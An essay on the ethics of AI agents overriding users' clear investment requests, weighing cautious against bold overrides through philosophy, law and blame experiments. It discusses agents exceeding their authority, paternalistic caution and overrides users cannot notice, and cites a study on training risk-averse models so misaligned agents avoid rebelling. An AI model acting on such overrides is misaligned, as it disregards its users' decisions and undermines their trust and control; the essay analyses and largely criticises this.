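A person can be wronged without being harmed or even distressed. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill defended the harm principle, which holds that society may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein (2006) argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* that this principle, narrowly construed, fails to explain a familiar class of wrongs. In his example, someone enters a man's house while he is at work and naps in his bed. The intruder damages nothing, and the owner never finds out. The owner is no worse off, yet most people would say the intruder wronged him. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence.

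Suppose the intruder also mends a dripping tap, which saves the owner a €100 repair. If the owner found out, he might be pleased about the tap and still change the locks. Similarly, a user can be pleased about €14,000 and still object that the agent used her money for something she hadn't agreed to.

A defender of the harm principle might reply that uninvited visits are wrong because they usually carry some risk of harm, even if this one caused none. By that reasoning, the bold override was also wrong, because it exposed the user to an even chance of ending up €2,300 below the baseline. So both accounts lead to the same verdict on the €10,000 case, whatever the share pays.

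Ripstein's principle and the harm principle lead to different conclusions when there is no risk. Suppose the agent puts the money into an equally safe deposit at a different bank, which pays €10,310 instead of €10,300. On Ripstein's account, the user still has a complaint, while a defender of the harm principle would struggle to find one. Few users would care, but that may only show that the wrong is small. How serious it is plausibly depends on how much the choice mattered to her. She would have a stronger complaint if she had chosen the first bank because her brother works there. Ripstein writes about the limits of state power, so we would need a further argument to apply his principle to how much we should blame an agent.

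### Does later approval justify an override?

A user who finds €14,000 in her account may say she approves of the override. If the objection is that she didn't agree to it, it seems that agreeing afterwards could remove the objection.

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) bases her account of justified paternalism on actual consent. Her conditions, as quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), allow that consent to come before or after the interference. It can even be enough that the person is disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

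Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* contains an earlier version of the idea. He describes parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and calls this "future-oriented consent". But he presents it as a limit on parents' power over children, who can't yet make fully rational decisions. He then discusses people who agree in advance to be overruled, such as Odysseus, who tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Neither case gives much support to an agent that overrides a competent adult who has asked for something else.

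#### Being glad and giving up a complaint

Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) extends the idea to adults but separates consent from gratitude. In a case of Van De Veer's that Chwang discusses, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You are glad you weren't on board, but you can still think the gang wronged you and demand compensation. In Chwang's own example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad about the outcome and still ask him to pay for the soaked belongings.

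For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to demand compensation. A person can consent to something without wanting it to happen. A graduate student once cited a draft of his article and asked for permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire to see it cited, but he didn't mind and said so. By this standard, a user who is delighted with her €14,000 has not yet consented to the override, because she might take the money and still insist that the agent never do it again.

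#### What the agent could expect

Van De Veer also objected that a person might be killed by lightning before she can consent, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on chance. Chwang replies that prior consent faces the same difficulty. If permissibility depends on the facts, a surgeon can also act impermissibly by chance, for example if someone tricks him into believing that a patient agreed to an operation she had refused. If it depends on what someone can reasonably expect, a well-founded expectation of later consent is enough, even if the person dies before giving it.

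The second version suits a judge who wants to assess an agent by the evidence it had. On that version the good result doesn't help justify the override, because the justification depends on whether the agent had good reason to expect consent when it acted. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* takes a similar view of the man on Mill's unsafe bridge. Even if he condemns the people who stopped him, they were justified as long as they didn't know he would refuse consent, though they may not stop him again. If his later condemnation doesn't make their interference wrong, it is hard to see why later approval should justify an interference that was wrong when it happened.

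#### When the gain produces the approval

A user who asked for the safe option and approves of the override after a gain would probably have objected after a loss. If so, the agent could expect her approval only half the time, which is far too little to rely on. And if her approval did justify the override, two agents could do the same thing on the same evidence and one would have acted rightly and the other wrongly, which is the problem of moral luck again.

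Relying on expected approval could also encourage bad gambles. Suppose an agent replaces the safe option with a bet that has a 95 per cent chance of paying €10,400 and a 5 per cent chance of paying €5,300. Nineteen users in twenty end up €100 ahead and may well approve, but the bet pays €10,145 on average, €155 less than the safe option.

Chwang accepts that consent counts only if it comes about in an appropriate way. Brainwashing doesn't produce valid consent, because it bypasses a person's reason. A gain, unlike brainwashing, leaves the user able to think clearly, and she now also knows how the share did. But the agent didn't know that when it bought the share, so her approval may reflect outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision higher only because it turned out well.

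Chwang could reply that the user's reasons don't matter, because the complaint is hers and she can drop it. That is convincing for compensation, since she can waive what the agent's side owes her for any reason. It is less convincing for blame, because other people also have an interest in how the agent behaves. If a firm's agent makes 1,000 bold overrides, the roughly 500 users who gained can't excuse the firm on behalf of those who lost.

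One way to test her approval is to ask for it before anyone knows the result. If she learns about the purchase the next morning, while the share price is unchanged, and says she is happy to keep it, the gain can't have influenced her. Asking her later whether she would have minded a loss is a weaker test, because people who have gained can easily imagine that they would have accepted a loss. But an agent that can ask her the morning after could usually have asked her the day before, so her approval doesn't explain why it acted without her.

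She may also change her mind more than once. Suppose she approves of the override when the share is worth €14,000, keeps the share, and regrets the override when the price falls to €7,000. Chwang admits it is hard to say which opinion should count, and points out that people also change their minds before an interference. He reports Feinberg's view that the most voluntary decision counts, and suggests that in a tie the earlier one should perhaps count. If the user was calm and well informed throughout, this tie-break would favour her original request.

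### Keeping the gains and rejecting the losses

In the law of agency, a principal can usually choose whether to ratify a transaction that her agent had no authority to make. If she doesn't, she can hold the agent responsible for her loss. By analogy, a user could keep a share that went up and claim compensation for one that went down. But a principal generally has to know the important facts before she ratifies, and she must accept the whole transaction. If the agent bought two shares in a single order, she can't keep the one that rose and reject the other.

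Trust law has a similar rule for trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit. A trustee who makes an unauthorised investment must make good any loss, and he generally can't subtract a gain from a separate breach. The usual reason is that he made the gain with the beneficiary's property, so it already belongs to her and he can't use it to pay his own debt. If the gain and the loss came from the same breach, he owes only the net loss, if any.

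Suppose an agent makes two bold overrides for the same user, each with €10,000 and with independent results. The table shows how far above or below the baseline she ends up under three possible rules.

| What the two shares pay | No compensation | Gains offset losses | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14,000 each | +€7,400 | +€7,400 | +€7,400 |
| €14,000 and €8,000 | +€1,400 | +€1,400 | +€3,700 |
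| €8,000 each | −€4,600 | €0 | €0 |
| Average | +€1,400 | +€2,550 | +€3,700 |

Without an offset, the user keeps every gain and the overriding side covers every loss, so she averages €3,700 over the two overrides without risking anything. In finance, the right to take a gain without bearing the matching loss is called an option, and people normally pay for one. The overriding side can fairly complain that it is giving her this option for free, which costs it an average of €2,300 for the pair of overrides.

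But the agent creates the option each time it overrides her, and it can stop doing so by following her instructions. An offset would also encourage it to disregard those instructions more freely after lucky gains. If its first override gained €3,700, it could lose €2,300 on a second and owe her nothing. The rule against offsetting is therefore fairer than it first appears when the agent had no right to override her.

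The complaint is stronger if the user starts to exploit the rule. Suppose she discovers the first override, says nothing, and keeps giving the agent money, hoping for more overrides. She now knows that the agent overrides her instructions and is using it to gamble at someone else's expense. The same is true if she learns that the agent has bought a share and waits a month to see how the share performs before deciding whether to object. She should have to decide within a reasonable time of finding out, so that she can't base her decision on the result.

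It can also be hard to tell whether two overrides are separate. An agent that moves all of a user's savings into ten shares on one afternoon has arguably made a single override, so the gains on some shares should offset the losses on others. If it replaces one of her orders each month for ten months, that looks more like ten overrides, because she made a new request each time. A firm might reply that all ten came from a single policy. A court that accepted this too readily would reward the firm for building an agent that overrides its users systematically.

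These rules determine who gets the money. A user who ratifies an override usually gives up her legal complaint that the agent lacked authority. But she may ratify it only to keep the gain, so her decision is poor evidence that the agent acted well.

### Praise, and what a success proves

An agent can deserve praise for an override that was right at the time. The agent that bought a one-month insurance policy while its user was on a flight made a good decision, whether or not her house burned down the following week. If the house did burn down, the agent spared her a heavy loss and she has more to thank it for, but its decision was no better than if there had been no fire.

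When an override was not permitted, any praise must be for something other than the override. The surgeon in *Mohr v. Williams* can take credit for operating skilfully, but not for choosing which ear to operate on. In the €10,000 case, the agent showed no skill to praise, since it knew only that the odds were even. Where the odds are uncertain, however, someone defending the agent might argue that a good result shows it knew what it was doing.

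A calculation shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that a skilled agent's overrides succeed 70 per cent of the time and an unskilled agent's 50 per cent of the time, and that a particular agent is equally likely to be either. After one success, the chance that it is skilled is:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

One success raises the chance that the agent is competent from 50 to 58 per cent, and one failure lowers it to 37.5 per cent, so neither proves much. Someone who doesn't think a single success excuses an agent should be equally slow to call it incompetent after a single failure.

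A longer record is better evidence of skill. Each success multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, so ten in a row multiply them by about 29 and raise the chance that it is skilled to 97 per cent. But even a skilled agent succeeds ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. On average it succeeds seven times in ten, and that record would raise the chance that it is skilled only to about 69 per cent.

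The chance that an agent is skilled also depends on how common skilled agents are. If only one in ten is skilled, ten successes in a row raise that chance to 76 per cent instead of 97. A firm can also produce an impressive record by testing many agents and choosing which to advertise. If it tests 1,000 unskilled agents, about one will succeed ten times in a row by luck, and the firm may advertise that one. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If all ten shares rose because the whole market did, the ten successes are little better evidence of skill than one success would be.

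Even a convincing record of success is mainly information the agent can give the user. Suppose success means picking a share that pays €14,000 rather than €8,000. After one success, the chance that the agent's next pick succeeds is about 62 per cent, and a cautious user with r(p) = p² would still narrowly prefer the safe option. After ten successes in a row, the chance is about 69 per cent, and she would value the share at roughly €10,900. If the agent shows her the record and she finds it convincing, she can ask for the share herself.

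## Whether cautious and bold overrides deserve the same blame

In the €10,000 case, an unlucky cautious override leaves the user €3,700 below the baseline, compared with €2,300 for an unlucky bold one. Anyone who wants to blame the cautious agent less therefore needs a reason other than the size of the shortfall, even though "I only played safe" sounds like a better excuse than "I only took a chance".

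### Caution when nobody knows what the user wants

One reason comes from Buchak's (2017) Risk Principle, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should follow that person's risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable one.

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but she thinks you should choose ice for him. If you chose heat, you would be open to criticism even if the injury turned out to be a spasm, and even if he would have chosen heat himself.

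In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) gives another example, in which a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts don't work. She needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without them. Buchak concludes that caution seems to be "the default, and the choice without fault".

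The default has limits. Buchak speculatively suggests that a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possible results up to about five times as much as the better half. At that limit, r(0.5) is about one sixth and the bold option is worth €9,000, so an agent that knows nothing about its user should choose the safe option. But with r(p) = p^2.5, which is almost as cautious, the agent should buy the share for a stranger if the chance of success is above about 68 per cent.

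Buchak admits she doesn't know why people can fault a chooser for a bad result that could have been better, but not for a good result that could have been better still. She gives a partial answer in an earlier paper, arguing that the chooser owes some justification whenever another choice would have turned out better, and a stronger one if the person ended up badly off. For example, "It might have been a spasm" is a poor justification to give someone in intense pain. This describes the asymmetry more precisely but does little to explain it.

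She also supports the principle by arguing that it fits how people choose for others and what they complain about. The evidence on how people choose is mixed. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu which found that, depending on the context, people choose more cautiously or more boldly for others than for themselves.

The carpool example also compares a possible death with a short delay. Suppose instead that the car has a worn wiper blade, rain is unlikely, and stopping to replace the blade would make a passenger miss a job interview. The driver then seems to need permission to stop. Thoma also reports Hecht's argument that gambling for someone can be permissible if it might lift him to a minimally decent life. If a stranger needs €14,000 for an operation, a guaranteed €10,300 may be no use to him. So even when nobody knows what a person wants,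 caution isn't always blameless.

### What a clear request does to the excuse

In an override, the agent knows what the user wants. If she has asked for the share and values it at €11,000, the Risk Principle requires the agent to buy it. Buchak leaves open whether the chooser must know the person's attitude to risk in general, in the relevant area of life, or in the choice at hand. A clear request shows the user's attitude in the choice at hand, which is the one the agent has to carry out.

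The request also changes what the agent can say afterwards. If an agent with no instructions buys the safe option and the share then pays €14,000, it can tell the user that it didn't know whether she would accept the risk. It can't truthfully say that if she clearly asked for the share. If it buys the share at her request and the price falls, it can say that she judged the risk worth taking, so it isn't at fault for buying it.

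Buchak also holds that nobody may shift benefits between a person's possible outcomes unless that person chooses it. Cautious and bold overrides both do this, because each leaves the user better off if the share moves one way and worse off if it moves the other. The user would be free to make that trade herself, because she would bear the result if it went badly.

One defence of caution might hold even when the user has made a clear request. Thoma reports that Buchak has also treated choosing for another person as a matter of fairness among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. An agent could then say that it protected the future self who would have ended up with €8,000. Thoma asks why this reasoning should stop once the chooser knows the person's attitude. A good answer is that the unlucky future self is the same woman who asked for the share. Her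 complaint about the risk would be about her own earlier decision, and the agent can't use that complaint to justify overriding the decision.

The excuse still works when the agent has real doubts about what she asked for. Suppose her message breaks off, the agent can't reach her, and it has to invest the money within the hour. If it picks the safe option, she has little to complain about even if she wanted the share. Buchak also leaves open whether a chooser must follow an unreasonable attitude. That might support refusing an order to put a retirement fund into lottery tickets, but not overriding an ordinary request for a share.

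#### An agent that is cautious by design

A firm might say that its agent simply has a cautious character. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be cautious about their own resources, so that an agent with bad aims would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on rebelling. They wanted the models to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the Gemma models, the caution also carried over to money for another user, though more weakly than to some other resources they tested.

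An attitude to risk that suits an agent's own resources may be absurd for a user's savings. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the bold option is worth only about €8,070 under the attitude in that study. An agent that applied this attitude in full to the user's money would turn down the bold option even if the safe one paid €8,100. That is far more cautious than Buchak's limit, under which the bold option is worth €9,000. The agent's design explains why it overrode the user, but whoever built it or chose it for the job still has to defend using it with her money.

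### Gold dropped on an island

In a 1999 paper on harm and procreation, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a different reason to favour caution. In her example, someone drops gold on the inhabitants of an island and injures one of them. Even if the gold leaves the injured man better off overall, he never agreed to risk injury to become richer. Shiffrin claims that preventing a greater harm to someone can justify injuring him without his consent, but giving him a pure benefit, one that doesn't also spare him a harm, cannot. For example, someone may break a man's arm to drag him out of a burning car, but not to make him rich.

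A bold override looks like the gold drop, because the agent exposes the user to a loss to make her richer. A cautious override looks more like the rescue, because the agent makes her give something up to protect her from a loss. If the comparison holds, acting without her consent is worse in a bold override than in a cautious one.

But "protecting her from a loss" may describe the same act as "denying her a gain". By choosing the safe option, the agent removed both her chance of ending up €2,000 below her original sum and her chance of ending up €4,000 above it. A firm can defend that choice by mentioning only the possible loss. It can defend a bold override just as selectively, by saying that the override saved a timid investor from poverty in old age.

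To stop this relabelling, we need a test of harm that doesn't depend on how the firm describes the override. One possible test is whether the user would end up in a bad condition, such as being unable to pay her rent, and not just with less money. If she has €200,000 elsewhere, ending up with €8,000 instead of €10,300 does her no harm of that kind. If the €10,000 is her rent for the year, it might. But if a user needs €12,000 for urgent treatment, the safe option leaves her without enough, and only the share could prevent that harm.

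Shiffrin's distinction is therefore between preventing harm and providing benefits, not between caution and boldness. It supports cautious overrides more often than bold ones, because risky options cause more emergencies than they resolve. It also applies best when the person can't be asked. The man in the burning car hasn't refused help, but the user who asked for the share has in effect refused the safe option.

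### Losses and missed gains

Courts tend to compensate losses more readily than missed gains, which might suggest that a cautious override is a less serious wrong. This is partly because losses are easier to prove. An account statement shows a loss, while a missed gain depends on what would have happened otherwise. That reason doesn't apply to the €10,000 case, where everyone can look up what the share paid.

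Another possible reason is that a missed gain isn't a harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* notes that we tend to think the law should let people seek compensation if, and only if, they have suffered some harm. On that view, a user who missed €14,000 has a claim only if harm is measured from the baseline rather than from her original €10,000.

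The original €10,000 is a poor baseline for measuring the user's loss once she has given an instruction. Suppose she tells a human broker to buy the share, he forgets, and the price rises by 40 per cent. It would be strange for him to reply that she has lost nothing because her money is still in the account, since she used him to get the share. An agent that deliberately didn't buy the share is in a worse position than a broker who forgot.

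Caution can mean giving up very large gains. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares the hypothetical performance of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. Over that period, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. A saver who had asked for the aggressive portfolio and got the conservative one would have ended up about $500,000 short. The aggressive portfolio also had a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent, against 14 per cent for the conservative one, so many people would reasonably have chosen the conservative one. But a saver who had chosen the aggressive portfolio would have good reason to complain about the lost chance of growth.

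Buchak's account of justification allows for this complaint. In her view, whenever another choice would have turned out better, the chooser owes some explanation, even to someone who has done fairly well. The agent may owe a less weighty explanation to a user with €10,300 than to one with €8,000, because she is better off. But pointing out that she is still €300 up doesn't explain why the agent ignored her request.

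### What each override costs before the result

A judge who doesn't yet know what the share pays can compare the two overrides by what each costs the user, according to her own weighting. A bold override costs the user with r(p) = p² €800, and a cautious override costs the risk-neutral user, with r(p) = p, €700. The €100 difference comes from the choice of users, as the table shows.

| User's risk function | Value of the bold option | Override that goes against her | Cost to her |
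|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p^0.5 | €12,240 | Cautious | €1,940 |
| r(p) = p | €11,000 | Cautious | €700 |
| r(p) = p^1.2 | €10,610 | Cautious | €310 |
| r(p) = p² | €9,500 | Bold | €800 |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | €9,060 | Bold | €1,240 |

A cautious override can cost from almost nothing to nearly €2,000, depending on how strongly the user prefers the share. We can therefore judge an override's seriousness better by how much the user cared about the choice than by whether the override was cautious or bold.

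#### Twenty cautious overrides

The expected loss from cautious overrides adds up when an agent makes them repeatedly. Suppose the risk-neutral user asks for the bold option 20 times, with €10,000 each time and independent results, and the agent chooses the safe option every time. She ends up with €206,000. Her own choices would have paid €220,000 on average, so the expected shortfall is 20 × €700 = €14,000.

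If k of the 20 shares had succeeded, she would have had €(160,000 + 6,000k). That is more than €206,000 if at least 8 succeed, which has about an 87 per cent chance of happening. A single cautious override has an even chance of leaving her worse off than her own choice, but 20 of them together very probably will. An agent that defends each one as a small precaution leaves out their combined cost.

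Repetition has the opposite effect on bold overrides. A cautious user whose agent made 20 of them would have the same 87 per cent chance of getting more money than she asked for. Buchak points out that repeating a gamble reduces its risk, so people with quite different attitudes to risk usually agree about a long series. The user with r(p) = p² rejects a single share, but if she weighs the combined result of 20, she values them at about €212,500 and prefers them to the safe options. She would narrowly prefer the shares even in a series of six.

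This is a good reason for the agent to show her the calculation, but it doesn't justify 20 bold overrides, because she may have reasons to treat each investment separately. If each €10,000 has to pay for something different, such as this year's rent and next year's, a gain may come too late to make up for an earlier loss. And if all 20 investments depend on the same share, she has an even chance of ending up €46,000 below the baseline.

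### Whether the user can notice and undo the change

A bold override that goes wrong is easy to notice, because the user's balance falls to €8,000. After a cautious override, she sees €10,300 and may never check what the share did. In other kinds of choice, she may be unable to check. Suppose she asks her agent to request a salary of €60,000, but it requests €55,000 to reduce the risk of rejection, and the employer accepts at once. Even if she finds out what the agent did, nobody knows whether the employer would have paid the other €5,000.

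This may explain why people complain less about cautious overrides, but it doesn't make those overrides less wrong. It also gives firms a bad incentive, because a firm that judged its agent by the number of complaints would conclude that cautious overrides were harmless. A thousand cautious overrides of risk-neutral users would cost those users a combined €700,000 on average, but each user would see a profit of €300. A thousand bold overrides would leave about 500 users with a visible loss.

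Users who notice an override early can often reverse it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the users notice a bold override before the price moves, because an unfamiliar share appears in their account, but only one in ten notices a cautious override in time. If reversing it is free, the average cost of the bold override to users with r(p) = p² falls from €800 to €400, while the average cost of the cautious override to risk-neutral users falls only from €700 to €630. An override that looks milder can therefore do more damage because fewer users catch it.

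Safe options are sometimes easier to undo, which could be a reason to blame cautious overrides less. A user whose money is in cash can still buy the share tomorrow, but she can't buy it at yesterday's price, just as a user with an unwanted share can sell it but can't recover what it has already lost. Some chances also disappear completely, as when an agent declines to bid in an auction. The judge has to ask how easily the particular change could have been reversed, and either override may turn out to be the easier one to reverse.

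Losing money the user already has can still do more damage than missing a gain, because people make plans with the money they have. If she has booked a course that costs €9,500, she has to give it up if her money falls to €8,000, but she can keep the booking if she only misses the gain to €14,000. An agent that knows about the course and buys the share anyway deserves more blame than one that gambles with spare money. Similarly, if she asked for the share because the course costs €12,000, an agent that knows this and chooses the safe option makes the course unaffordable.

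### The difference that remains

Cautious overrides will be justified more often than bold ones, because a safer option is more likely to prevent a grave and irreversible loss. An agent that makes a justified override isn't to blame. If neither override is justified, and the user's request was clear and the stakes for her were the same in both cases, the agent's side deserves the same blame for replacing her choice with a safer one as with a riskier one.

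Blame can still differ because of what the agent knew. A bold override is often worse because it risks money the user is probably relying on. A cautious override can be worse if she needed the larger sum, or if the agent keeps making the same change where she is unlikely to notice. In the €10,000 case, the user has no plans that depend on the outcome and can see what the share paid, so an agent that says it was playing safe has no better excuse than one that says it expected her to make more money.

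## How people assign blame in experiments

An agent that overrides its user to play safe may have no better excuse than one that does so to gamble, but people may judge the two differently. Experiments can show how people judge such agents, though not how they should. Some researchers ask directly about blame, while others ask how satisfied someone is, how acceptable an act was, or how large a bonus the agent should get. These measures can differ from blame, since a person can cut an agent's bonus without thinking that it did anything wrong.

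### Paying an agent by the roll of a die

Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, tested whether people hold an agent responsible for pure chance. Their main experiment had 304 participants from first-year economics courses. In each of ten rounds, one student, the agent, chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of another student, the principal. In one round, for example, the agent chose between $12 for certain and a one-in-four chance of $30. A public roll of a four-sided die then settled the lottery, so the principal learned its result even if the agent had picked the certain payment.

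The principal then divided as much as $15 between the agent and another picked at random. The experimenters provided the money and kept whatever the principal didn't give away, so principals gained nothing by giving less.

When the agent had chosen the lottery, principals paid the agent more on average if the lottery won than if it lost. This happened in every round that had both winning and losing lotteries, and the difference was statistically significant in all five rounds with enough cases to test. But principals may have paid more after a win because winning $30 made them feel generous.

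The rounds in which the agent chose the certain payment rule out that explanation, because the principal then received the same sum whatever the die roll. Principals could see what they had missed, and they still paid the agent less if the lottery would have won. The difference was significant in six of the seven rounds with enough cases, including the choice between $12 and a one-in-four chance of $30, which was worth only $7.50 on average.

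The quality of the choice also made some difference, though the result mattered much more. Principals were more generous after a losing lottery if it had clearly been the better bet, such as an even chance of $20 against a certain $6. The pattern held among another 250 students, who had to bear a cost for the money they gave, and when the experiment ran for 25 rounds.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people apply a habit from ordinary life. An employer usually can't see how hard an employee has thought about a decision, so paying by results encourages effort. Principals may do the same when a die determines the result, even though no amount of effort could have changed the roll. If that is right, people may be especially inclined to judge AI agents by results, because users can't see how carefully a firm tested its agent.

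The experiment is limited as evidence about overrides because the principals never said which option they wanted, which left the agents nothing to override. The payments also can't show whether bad results count for more than good ones. If an agent gets $8 after a good result and $5 after a bad one, the principal may have rewarded the good result, penalized the bad one, or both. To tell which, we would need to know what the principal would have paid before the die was rolled.

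In *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, an experiment that a University of Vienna researcher completed in March 2025, agents choose between two lotteries, one of which is better for anyone who wants more money, however cautious they are. Principals see the choice and both results, then decide whether to award a bonus. The experiment can test whether people reward an agent who chose the worse lottery and got lucky, when a reasonable difference in risk attitude can't explain the choice. It doesn't test what happens when an agent replaces one reasonable choice with another.

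### Whether following instructions protects the agent

*Good decision vs. good results*, by König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, studied agents who made risky investments for principals. The principals knew exactly what strategy the agent had used, but how they rated the agent and rewarded them financially still depended heavily on the random result. When the researchers had principals tell the agent how much to invest, the principals were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

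This is the closest evidence on overriding a risk preference, and it suggests that a good result can excuse an override. Applied to the €10,000 case, it suggests that a user who asked for the safe option and ended up with €14,000 would be happier with her agent than a user who asked for the share, got it, and ended up with €8,000.

But one of these users has €6,000 more than the other, and her agent also disobeyed her. The comparison shows that obedience couldn't make up for a bad result, but it doesn't show that obedience was worthless. To measure how much obedience protects an agent from blame, we would have to compare two failed investments of the same size, only one of which the principal had asked for. The finding alone therefore doesn't justify a firm in overriding its users.

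A user can also be glad of her winnings and still object to the override, so satisfaction doesn't mean she has no complaint. An agent can ignore a requested level of investment by investing either too much or too little, and the main result doesn't show whether principals forgive one more readily than the other.

### When a machine takes the wheel

Experiments on cars are more like an AI override, because a machine can take control from a person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and their colleagues asked people to judge crashes in cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the backup driver did nothing while the main driver headed for the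 pedestrian.

Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score of up to 100. In the first study, with 786 people, a driver who made a bad intervention scored about 64 points more than one who had stayed on the safe course. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made almost no difference. In another study, with 382 people, the gap was about 58 points. People put most of the blame on whoever wrongly took over, but not all of it, since even a machine driver that had done nothing wrong scored about 19 in the first study.

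When both drivers made mistakes, however, human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machines in both studies. A machine backup driver scored 68 if the main driver was also a machine, but 53 if the main driver was a human who had made the first error. In three later studies, humans scored only 3 to 11 points higher than machines.

This suggests that people will blame an AI agent heavily for replacing a sensible request with a worse action. They may be more lenient if they think the request was foolish too, even when the agent made matters worse. That could be unfair to a user with an unusual attitude to risk, because observers may mistake a reasonable gamble for an error.

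The crashes differ from the €10,000 case because the victim is a pedestrian who accepted none of the risk, and because swerving into her is a clear mistake that no attitude to risk could justify. Every story also ends in a death, so the experiments can't show whether people would have excused the driver if the pedestrian had escaped by luck.

### Nurses who override a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues describe four experiments that recruited about 2,100 people in all. Participants read a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses medication and a nurse who is either a human or a robot. A doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes the medication because he might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't strictly necessary. The nurse then either forces him to take it or respects his refusal.

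In several experiments, participants judged a human or robot nurse who either respected a patient's refusal to take medicine or forced him to take it. Forcing him resembles a cautious override if he knows that going without the medicine is riskier. Participants rated the nurse's behaviour on ten seven-point items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. In the smallest experiment, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, people generally preferred the nurse to respect the refusal. They rated a robot that forced the medicine about one point lower than a human who did the same, but rated the robot and the human alike when the nurse respected the refusal.

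Participants in the larger experiments also disapproved more of robots than of humans. In one experiment with 500 people, the gap between a robot and a human who forced the medicine was 1.44 points. The gap remained when the robot was described as competent, and when an AI doctor gave the order.

Participants generally favoured respecting the patient's autonomy, but they approved more of an incompetent human nurse who forced the medicine than of one who disobeyed the doctor by respecting the patient's refusal. They may have trusted the doctor's judgement more than the nurse's. An AI agent doesn't normally have to defy anyone else to do what its user asks, so approving of a nurse who respects a refusal isn't quite the same as approving of an agent that follows a request.

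In a related experiment, researchers gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, a story without physical force. A human or robot nurse caring for a patient at home explained the effects of the medicine, then either accepted the patient's refusal or insisted that the patient had to take it. Participants rated accepting the refusal 5.16 out of 7 for moral acceptability and insisting 4.54. This time, the ratings did not differ significantly between human and robot nurses. People's stronger disapproval of robots may therefore depend partly on the use of force, though the two stories also differed in other ways.

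Participants in that experiment also thought the insistent nurse was more competent and trustworthy, but much less warm. So people can respect an agent's expertise and still object when it uses that expertise to overrule someone. The story stopped before anyone took or missed a dose, so the results can't show what people would think once the patient's health had improved or worsened.

#### Acceptable behaviour and responsible agents

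People can disapprove of a robot's behaviour more than a human's without holding the robot more responsible. In the experiment with 524 people, participants rated the human nurse's moral responsibility at 4.44 out of 7 and the robot's at 3.30, although they found the behaviour of both equally acceptable.

Laakasuo and colleagues found a similar attitude when they interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes. Many were unsure who should answer for a robot that forced medicine on a patient, but they were adamant that the robot wasn't responsible. Two thirds named the supervising doctor or the programmer. This fits the idea that the overriding side includes the people behind the agent. It also means that a low blame score for "the AI" doesn't show that participants considered the firm that built it blameless, unless they could blame the firm separately.

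### Why results seem to matter more in finance

In an experiment that analysed ratings from 267 people, Laakasuo and colleagues also varied whether the patient died from a sudden illness the next day or stayed in the same condition. They describe their findings as robust against moral luck, which might suggest that people ignored the death. That would differ strikingly from the financial experiments, where results matter most.

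The death lowered participants' approval of the nurse, but the gap between robots and humans stayed the same. The death's effect size, measured by partial eta squared, was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for forcing the medicine. (Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.) An effect of 0.07 is equivalent to a difference between two groups of a little over half a standard deviation, which is not negligible given that the story never linked the illness to the nurse.

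The death also lowered approval by a similar amount whether the nurse had forced the medicine or respected the refusal. Obedient agents lost approval in the investment experiment too.

The remaining contrast probably comes partly from the questions people were asked. A client's satisfaction depends on how much money she has, whereas asking whether an act was inhumane makes people think about the act itself. Money can't be the whole explanation, because principals in the die experiment penalised agents for missed gains even when the principals' own payment hadn't changed. But those principals were deciding on a bonus, which people are used to linking to results.

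The link between the choice and the result also differs. Losing the lottery is the risk the agent chose, while the patient's illness came from somewhere else. If he had died from a reaction to the medicine, participants might have judged the nurse who forced him to take it much more harshly. But the story mentioned no cause, so some may have suspected a reaction anyway and judged the nurse for possible carelessness, not just for bad luck.

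Principals have their own money at stake and participants reading about a nurse don't, but this can't by itself explain much of why principals judge by results, because bystanders in other experiments do too. Gurdal and colleagues review a long line of studies, including Baron and Hershey's from 1988, in which people read about a stranger's decision and rated it more favourably after a good result. Results also affected how ethical people thought a decision was and how much punishment they thought it deserved.

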